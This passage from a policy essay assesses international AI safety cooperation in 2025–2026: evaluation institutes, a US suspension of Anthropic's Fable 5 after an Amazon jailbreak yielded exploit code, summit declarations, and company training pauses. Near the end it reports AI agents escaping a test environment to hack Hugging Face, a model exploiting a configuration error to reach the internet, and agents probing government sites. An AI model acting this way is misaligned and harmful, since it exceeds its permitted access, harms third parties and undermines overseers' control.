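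Much of the centre's published work concerns Chinese models. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. Both developers publish their models' weights, so the American centre needed nobody's permission. Such testing can continue even when relations between governments are poor, but it comes after release, when nobody can recall the model.

The centre has also worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry, and Scale keeps the questions private so that models will not have seen them before the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. Models usually answered even when they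 recognised that a question could serve a dangerous purpose. Findings like these would be useful to a regulator, but neither the centre nor Scale can require a developer to act on them.

A separate American process may matter more than the centre. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides, based on classified tests, which models can hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but Trump pulled it over worries about competition with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*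 (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), expects the new assessments to build on the centre's existing ones.

The order also specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The United States thus has an official capability threshold, but crossing it leads only to an invitation to cooperate.

### What the network does

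The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration and its developers now make some of the best openly published models.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a first joint test at that meeting. They had tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on general knowledge, on its tendency to make things up, and in several languages. Later rounds added more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Because the model was public, the institutes did not have to share secrets or ask a company's permission. The test therefore did not show whether members would share an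 unreleased model with one another.

Joint testing is difficult because two teams can get quite different scores from the same model by changing how long it may work on a problem, how many tries it gets, or what counts as a right answer. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which addresses this problem and was completed in July 2026 around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators (testers outside the developer), who should first decide what they want to know and choose relevant tests. They should then keep their settings and scoring comparable with other people's. Next, they should work on elicitation, which means improving their instructions and tools until the model performs as well as it can, because a low score may only show that the tester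 did not try hard enough. Finally, they should keep proper logs and check them for faults.

Three members published shorter pieces on open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute advised evaluators short of time or money to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The institutes could ask the same of themselves, since most of their work informs only the developer's decisions.

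By the time of the Seoul meeting, the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American body had already dropped "safety" from its own name, though Singapore and Canada still call theirs safety institutes. The network's new name implies a weaker commitment, since a government can help to improve measurements without accepting that anything needs limiting. The British institute's account of the Seoul meeting presents better testing largely as a way to build trust and so help people adopt AI.

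Agreeing on test methods is like agreeing on a reporting format in the first section's coordination game, so the network's success at it is weak evidence of whether its members would cooperate when one of them had something to lose. Two episodes in 2026 provided better evidence.

### Washington suspends two models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it under export control law to cut off both models' access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The main source is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*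 reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The directive was the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and involved routine defensive work. It reported that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that the US government had at first offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, which made the claim easier for others to check.

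Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reportedly blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The American centre tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

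Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing of new models, and now his commerce secretary was talking about approving one. The two are legally compatible because the order only declined to create a new power, and the government used an existing one. The episode showed that an American administration can take a frontier model off the market within hours, contrary to pessimists who assumed that no government would interrupt a leading company's product.

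The suspension fell short of a limit on AGI because it concerned who could use the models, and Anthropic could keep developing more capable ones throughout. It also followed no published standard. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It said the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they work for, and how easy they are to use and discover. Governments would need something like this before they could write a rule that companies could follow.

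### Britain loses access and regains it

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

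On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately replied. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

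A senior American official explained the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Another stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with earlier cases. A British minister had told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the institute had tested Astra only weeks before the request. Perhaps the Americans had finished first in those cases. The request does match Trump's June order, under which the American government sees a model before other trusted partners.

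The dispute lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited the breakthrough to a recent gathering of ministers and technology executives with King Charles.

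Narayan's announcement proves less than the headlines implied. Argon was the only model he named, and Google was not among the companies that the White House had reportedly asked to hold back. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed the wider loss of access. The evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing consists of press reports and Narayan's general statement. He acknowledged that the sharing might not last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

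The British testers lost access even though the two governments were close allies and founding members of the same network, and had completed common testing guidance only two months earlier. The network has no rule obliging a member to let another see a model, so the British had to rely on lobbying. But the reversal came quickly, which suggests that the White House had little at stake in keeping them out, or that the companies wanted the British tests.

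### Has a finding ever changed a release?

The institutes' testing has led companies to change some products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had fixed security flaws the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer, and Anthropic described reworking some of its safeguards after British and American testers broke them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's "dozens of vulnerabilities" are further evidence of this. The evidence for these repairs is good, because the companies described them and had little reason to invent embarrassing flaws. But repairing a product makes it safer without affecting the company's decision to sell it.

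It is much harder to find a release that an institute's findings delayed or stopped. There are three candidates from 2026.

- **Mythos, April.** The institute's alarming assessment came when Anthropic had already confined the model to selected users, who included the institute itself. The company made its decision first.
- **Fable 5, June.** A government stopped the model and the developer changed it before it returned. The finding came from Amazon, though, after the British and American testers had examined the safeguards for weeks and failed to find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the centre as reviewing the safeguards before the controls came off. It helped to end the suspension and did not cause it.
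- **GPT-5.6, June.** Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit this model to vetted partners. There is no sign that an institute's test prompted the request.

The public record would probably miss some short delays caused by an institute's findings. A company that postponed a launch by two weeks to fix a problem an institute had found would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the institute would want to keep the company's trust. So the lack of public examples is moderate evidence that institutes do not cause small delays. It is stronger evidence that they have never stopped a major release outright, because customers, journalists and rivals watch for major releases and employees talk.

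### Two ways to read the institutes

The institutes can be seen as a step towards binding limits because a rule against models with certain dangerous abilities is useless unless someone outside the company can tell whether a given model has them. Three years ago hardly any government employed people who could do this. Now several do, and institutes in several countries, including the American one, use the British institute's open testing tool, Inspect. The June suspension supports this argument, because once Washington had stopped a model, it needed someone to check the repair, and the centre was available to do it.

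This holds for limits on what models can do, but much less for limits on how they are made. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, calls for people who can track chips and check their use. Testing a finished model also comes too late to enforce a rule against building it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute, which belongs to neither AI superpower, work with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research, on a research agenda for a neglected subject such as verification. That would do more for a future treaty than another round of pre-release tests, particularly if China accepted the results.

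On the other reading, testing lends approval to releases that go ahead anyway. On 12 June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by citing the thousands of hours that the British institute, the American government and others had spent attacking its safeguards. The British minister in the Lords also cited the institute's early access to reassure peers. An institute that depends on companies for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The same worry applies to the outside auditors that companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026.

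There is something to this, but the institutes don't simply approve whatever companies give them. The British one called Mythos the most capable model at cyber offence it had seen and published unwelcome findings about its successor. If companies valued its approval so highly, releasing Mythos 5.1 without it would have hurt Anthropic, but no harm was visible. This counts against both readings, because it means that outside testing neither protects companies much nor hinders them much.

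The tests would become a limit if someone with authority committed in advance to act on a bad result. The European Union has come close to this, since its Commission can restrict the sale of a model under the AI Act. Britain has the best-funded testers of any government but has not given them that power. Doing so would take an act of Parliament rather than a treaty, so British politics explains the gap more than the difficulty of international coordination does.

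### The five questions

1. Did the parties that matter join? The United States, Britain and the European Union did, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all given the British testers early access. China is outside the network. Since September 2026 British access has also depended on what the White House will tolerate.

2. Is there a stated limit? No. The American order calls for a threshold, but it concerns hacking alone, its tests are classified, and crossing it obliges nobody to stop.

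3. Is there verification or a penalty? There is verification, and more of it than Bletchley or Seoul produced, because skilled outsiders examine models before release. They do so by invitation, and Anthropic suffered no known penalty for withholding Mythos 5.1. The June suspension was a real sanction, but it came from export control law and from officials outside the institutes.

4. Did anyone do or forgo something because of it? Companies handed over unreleased models and repaired flaws that the testers found, which they might otherwise have missed. There is no known case of a company giving up a release because of an institute's findings.

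5. Did it make a later limit easier? Technically, yes, since a government that wanted to enforce a limit on capabilities could now hire or borrow people who know how to measure them. Politically, the gain is smaller. The American body has instructions to resist foreign regulation, and the autumn dispute showed other governments that they can lose sight of American models at Washington's request.

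## The Paris summit, 2025, and the American refusal to sign

France hosted the third summit in the series at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name, calling it the AI Action Summit. Later that year, Britain and the United States also dropped the word from the names of their institutes. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Many pessimists think the cooperation begun at Bletchley fell apart in Paris. Whether they are right depends on what the statement said and why the two governments refused to sign it.

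### From safety to action

The new name had nothing to do with Donald Trump's return to power, since it was in use before the November 2024 election. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes a passage in which ministers in Seoul referred to "the AI Action Summit in France" in May 2024.

France also widened the agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli argues that this turnout made agreement much harder but suited France's aim of attracting money.

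President Emmanuel Macron announced pledges of €109 billion for French AI over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the Commission would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that more than 60 European companies and investors had promised. Other accounts put the public share at €58 billion, apparently because they include a separate programme of "AI factories". In the weeks before the summit, OpenAI had announced its $500 billion Stargate project, and the Bank of China had offered $137 billion for AI infrastructure. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet argued in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that this investment race was likely to make AI more dangerous.

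The organisers gave severe risks very little attention. They put the discussion of Yoshua Bengio's recently published International AI Safety Report in a back room. The programme had no session on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul to publish by this date. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that other organisations hastily arranged presentations on frameworks and security threats in hotels around Paris. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them.

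US Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day, in his first address abroad since taking office. He said that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that the future of AI is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. A Times article, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, lists his four principles: American AI should remain the gold standard, governments should not regulate the industry excessively, AI should be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship.

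Much of the speech was a complaint about European law. Vance said the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police what officials call misinformation, and that some small firms blocked European users to avoid the cost of complying with data protection rules. He warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, which may protect them from smaller competitors. The dangers he did take seriously came from authoritarian governments, seemingly China, that use AI for surveillance and propaganda.

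Macron, who spoke later, favoured cutting red tape but said people would reject AI unless regulation gave them reason to trust it. Caroli points out that the French and American governments both wanted to talk less about rights and risks and more about investment, energy and light regulation. The American refusal to sign therefore did not come from a disagreement with France over how fast AI should advance.

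### What the signatories agreed

The summit's closing text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada published it with a list of signatories, who affirmed six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance.

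The signatories' concrete steps were modest. Founding members launched a platform and incubator to support public-interest AI projects in areas such as data, computing power and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Italy approved the text but reserved judgement on joining the platform because there were too few details, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

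One short paragraph deals with safety. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency.

The Paris statement does not mention loss of control, cyber-attacks, biological weapons or catastrophic harm, and the word "frontier" does not appear. France, China and India had all acknowledged the potential for such harm at Bletchley. The Seoul ministers had agreed to identify thresholds of severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds or proposals for them, and it sets no new date. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the public that the statement "builds on" the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. That is hard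 to reconcile with the text, which praises the earlier agreements but does not appear to develop them.

Stuart Russell, one of the scientists who had called for red lines before Bletchley, described the omission as "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" after seeing a leaked draft. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called the energy observatory an important step forward and the public-interest platform promising, though he too wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks.

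Others were glad to see less emphasis on extinction. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, calls the change a "welcome shift" away from the rhetoric of Bletchley. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise described Paris as a return to "genuine AI risks", and argued that governments still needed institutes to test for them. These critics want governments to regulate AI, but are concerned about dangers other than extinction. The Paris text offered them little too, because the signatories mostly agreed to study the problems of jobs and energy.

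### How many signed

Counts of the signatories vary. On the evening of 11 February, Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, counted 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. Canada's list matches this, with 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 names. Caroli gives 61 "countries and regional blocs". Climate Action gives 63 signatories, counting 61 countries and the two unions.

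The totals differ partly because only some writers count the two unions. The list also seems to have grown. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French president's office said more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Three late signatures would raise the number of countries from 58 to 61.

China signed the statement, which surprised some observers, according to DW. India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and every large EU country also signed. Saudi Arabia, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. The most important non-signatories for this question are the United States and Britain, where Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

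### Why Britain and the United States refused

A spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

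Britain's complaint describes the text accurately. The declaration does not mention national security. The version that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a footnote restricting it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". But Britain had written the Bletchley Declaration, which was hardly clearer about governance, so vagueness cannot fully explain Britain's refusal to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

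Many people suspected that Britain was siding with Washington, which is plausible because Britain wanted American investment and refused to sign on the same day. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that week that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington and would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including American ones. Mandatory testing would have set Britain apart from the Trump administration, but Britain has still not introduced it, so Kyle's statement is now weaker evidence that Britain was acting independently. Britain may have refused both for its stated reasons and to please Washington, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

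The United States did not immediately explain its refusal to sign. According to the Times article, the administration opposed the wording on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal. Caroli also cites a reported dislike of multilateralism and of references to diversity and the environment. These reasons match Vance's speech and the administration's attacks on diversity programmes and climate policy at home. None of them concerns how capable AI should be allowed to become.

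Some who feared catastrophe from AI also wanted the United States to refuse to sign the declaration, because they thought it did too little. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, found "effectively nothing except for platitudes" in the leaked draft. He thought signing it would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

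### Did the Americans have safety language taken out?

A more serious charge against the American delegation is that it demanded silence about existential risk and then refused to sign anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that The Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had stipulated no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. Torchio (2025) makes the same claim in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, but names no source. The second Times article, published as the summit ended, mentions only the wording on inclusion and sustainability.

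The dates help in judging the charge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers aim to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the French summit |
| 5 November 2024 | Americans elect Trump |
| 14 January 2025 | EU governments discuss a draft of the statement |
| 20 January | Trump takes office |
| 30 January | Date on the leaked draft, which has no wording on severe risk |
| 4 February | The European Commission sends EU governments the final version |
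| 6 February | All EU governments approve it |
| 10 February | The summit opens, and The Times reports the American demands |
| 11 February | The United States and Britain refuse to sign |

The leaked draft and the published statement are nearly identical. One sentence about governance changed in the early February version and then changed back. Any mention of severe risk was already missing from the text on 30 January, so its absence was not the result of anything American officials asked for in the final days.

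The other two reported demands failed, since the signed statement refers repeatedly to the United Nations and devotes a paragraph to AI and energy. It would be odd if Washington had enough influence to remove existential risk but not these passages. The French had their own reason to leave existential risk out, because the head of the summit thought it was science fiction.

It is plausible that American officials asked for no mention of existential risk, though the evidence is one newspaper report that others repeated. There is very little evidence that they caused the omission. They could have made the request in Trump's first ten days, or French officials could have guessed what the new administration would want. The draft of 14 January would help to settle the question, because EU governments discussed it while Joe Biden was still president. If it contained a passage on severe risk, suspicion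 would fall on Washington. If it did not, the French left the subject out from the start.

The reason the language is missing matters to the argument about coordination. If the Americans removed it, a single powerful state vetoed the subject, but if the French left it out, a country that had signed at Bletchley dropped the subject without being forced to.

### The case for the pessimists

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the summit's outcome as a collective action problem, in which countries left to themselves put narrow interests above collective security. The article concludes that governments need meaningful agreements. A pessimist can accept its diagnosis and conclude that governments will not reach any.

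1. Governments had promised to do more about severe risk, and Paris was when part of the promise fell due. The Seoul ministers' statement on thresholds is on the record, and nobody disputes it.

2. They let the promise lapse when caution began to look expensive. The evidence for the timing is good. Macron used the summit to raise money and present French companies, among them Mistral AI, whose co-founder Cédric O had been his digital minister. Von der Leyen declared that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". The motive is an inference, though a natural one.

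3. Breaking the promise cost them nothing. It had no legal force and no penalty, and the Paris signatories could commend the Seoul summit while ignoring the work it had set them.

4. One election reversed the position of the country that matters most. The United States had signed at Bletchley and founded an institute. Within weeks of taking office Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had pushed for more safety checks, and issued his own to "enhance America's leadership", as DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) recounts. Three weeks into the presidency, Vance was mocking the subject of the first two summits.

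5. A binding limit would cost its members far more than a declaration, and would have to outlast many elections. Governments that drop cheap promises so easily should not be expected to make expensive ones, or to keep them.

France had renamed the summit and widened its agenda before the American election, so Trump's victory does not explain the turn away from safety in Paris. Trump did not undo the cooperation alone, but this does not weaken the pessimists' case. Two governments with different politics turned away from safety within a year, though only the American one had changed its leader.

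The last step is the most open to dispute, because leaving a treaty is harder than ignoring a declaration. If each American presidential election had a one-in-five chance of producing a president who abandons a limit on AI, the limit would have a 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, chance of surviving four elections. If inspections, trade penalties and the reactions of other members cut the chance of abandonment to one in twenty, the chance of survival would rise to about 81 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a pessimist has to establish that leaving a real limit would be nearly as easy as rescinding an executive order. Paris provides no evidence on that, since no such limit existed.

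### The case against

The Paris statement set no limits on AI for anyone to refuse. Signing it would have committed the United States to very little, and refusing to sign showed even less about whether Washington would accept a narrow agreement on dangerous models.

The American refusal to sign a harmless text does not show that the United States would refuse a more demanding one, because the two would differ in subject as well as in how much they demanded. The reported American objections were to the United Nations, diversity and the environment, and an agreement about AI-assisted cyber-attacks need not mention any of these. Ó hÉigeartaigh drew this conclusion soon after the summit. He advised against steering the next summit back to the Bletchley agenda and wanted separate channels for security risks, because these would threaten Vance's programme less and need fewer rules across the rest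 of society. He also thought that a major incident with a future model might raise governments' concern. The administration that scorned safety in Paris issued an order in June 2026 on models that can hack, which fits his expectation rather well but does not show that it would make binding commitments to other countries.

The change in tone also depended on who held office and who hosted. The Paris text might have read differently if another country had hosted or another candidate had won the American election, and later governments can return to the subject. But this helps the optimists less than they suppose. Pessimists can accept that some governments would cooperate, because they claim only that cooperation will not hold steadily enough for long enough, and a process that depends on the host and the president is not steady.

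The evidence that the work went on is more substantial. The institutes continued their joint tests, and Bengio's team published a second full report a year later. The side events were lively, and Caroli reports that some dealt specifically with loss of human control. China presented a new body as its answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute, and Chinese experts came to Paris to ask for cooperation on risk. Campos and Touzet also saw promising advances in risk management in the early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

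They also gave Britain's refusal the most hopeful interpretation, suggesting that it could be read as a defence of the Bletchley legacy, with Britain rejecting the text because it was too weak on security. They imagined Britain and the EU forming a bloc that marketed itself on safe AI. No such bloc had appeared by the end of 2026, and Britain had not given its institute legal powers, which would have been the obvious way to defend that legacy.

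However, governments give up little by taking part in joint tests and reports. It is good news about the institutes that this work survived a hostile summit, but it is weak evidence about whether governments will agree to restraint, which is where the pessimists expected failure.

Several of the facts people cite from Paris fit both accounts equally well. China's signature fits a government that wanted cooperation, but also one that saw a chance to look more responsible than the United States without giving anything up. Britain's refusal is consistent with wanting a stronger text and with wanting American favour. The statement was empty, which supports the pessimists' view that governments will agree only on trivialities, but also explains why the refusals meant so little. The scientific report was in a back room, as the pessimists stress, but it came out on time with the support of 30 countries.

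The missing thresholds are different, because governments had specified the work and when they hoped to finish it, then met in Paris without it. A defender of the summits can say that the ministers expressed only an ambition, or that companies and the EU took up thresholds instead. But of everything that happened in Paris, this is what a pessimist would have predicted and an optimist writing in May 2024 probably would not have.

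### Delhi, 2026, and Geneva, 2027

If Paris was an aberration caused by its host, later hosts should have brought severe risk back to the centre. After the summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, in favour of work at the United Nations and other existing bodies. The summits continued, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. It was called the AI Impact Summit, and its title, like that of the French summit, did not mention safety.

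Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said in Delhi that changing the name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" was "clearly a positive development", SpaceDaily reported. He complained that too many international forums still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to start. He also attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", with climate as an example. His speech is the best available confirmation that the reported reasons for the American refusal in Paris were the real ones, because he repeated them on the record a year later.

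António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the delegates the opposite, that AI was advancing faster than anyone could understand it, "let alone govern it". While delegates from dozens of countries prepared a closing declaration for Saturday 21 February, the Trump administration stood out for opposing central regulation, according to Common Dreams (2026). Endorsing the declaration would not have meant accepting a limit, so Kratsios's remarks are a better guide to American policy than whether his government endorsed it.

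Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, which may make the talks more expert but gives them less political weight. The Swiss government outlined its plans in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). It wants to focus on AI as a driver of innovation and on the conditions for developing it in a trustworthy way. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants to promote Switzerland as a place for research, with only minimal regulation.

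Members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament from all six parliamentary groups have objected and want the government to put the global risks of AI at the centre of the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* ("Switzerland should put risks at the centre of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva"). They think being a good host is not enough, and they ask for more resources and an explicit goal of verifiable results. Gerhard Andrey, a Green, called handling extreme risks particularly urgent, and Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party pointed to automated cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons.

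This is a better sign than anything in the French programme. Because the support comes from every group, a change of government in Switzerland would not necessarily end it, which partly answers the pessimists' worry about elections. But Switzerland is not a leading AI developer. Its members of parliament are asking for an agenda and measurable results, and they have not yet persuaded their own government.

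France, India and Switzerland differ in their politics, incomes and relations with Washington, yet each has preferred to present AI mainly as an opportunity, so it is hard to blame this on Macron or on one American election. Hosts have their own reasons to do so, since a summit about innovation attracts investors and offends nobody who might come, while one about limits invites refusals.

Conferences that promote a technology have helped lead to controls on it before. Campos and Touzet recall the Geneva conference of 1955, where governments shared knowledge about the civilian use of nuclear energy. They say such conferences drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a forum for nuclear governance at the height of the Cold War. They also mention a proposal from Oxford for summits with two tracks, one on the most capable models and one on the benefits of AI for a larger group of countries.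 The Swiss could adopt this format without asking anyone to accept a limit in advance. The nuclear comparison gives some hope that summits can lead to controls, but less hope that they will do so quickly, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968.

### The five questions

1. Did the parties that matter join? China, India and the European Union did, but the United States and Britain did not. Bletchley, which had about half as many signatories, included all of them.

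2. Is there a stated limit? No. The signatories did not repeat that the most capable models could cause catastrophe, and they did not take up the work on thresholds that ministers had begun in Seoul.

3. Is there verification or a penalty? No. The EU's own papers call the statement a non-binding instrument, and the observatories it welcomed will study energy and jobs.

4. Did anyone do or forgo something because of it? Some companies hurried out safety frameworks to meet the date of the summit, but the Seoul pledge was the cause. Nobody held back a model on account of the Paris statement. Governments and investors announced large sums for building more AI, some of which they would probably have spent anyway.

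5. Did it make a later limit easier? Probably not, and it may have made one slightly harder. Paris kept the series of meetings alive and China in the room. But the deadline for thresholds passed without a replacement, and the next two hosts took up the French emphasis on innovation. Anyone who wants the summits to produce a limit now has to persuade a host to put the subject back on the agenda first, as the Swiss members of parliament are trying to do.

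## Company pauses and government agreements in 2026

After the 2025 Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major incident with a future model might make governments worry more about severe risks. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing.

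The companies then stopped some of their own work, though no earlier agreement clearly forced them to. By the end of November, governments had reached six agreements about AI, none of which requires anyone to hold back a model.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced its first halt on 18 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run of this kind had stayed on hold until 28 August.

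The second halt began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Associated Press linked this pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI later said the reason was the research model's internet access, according to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's own count, which appears in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

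The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

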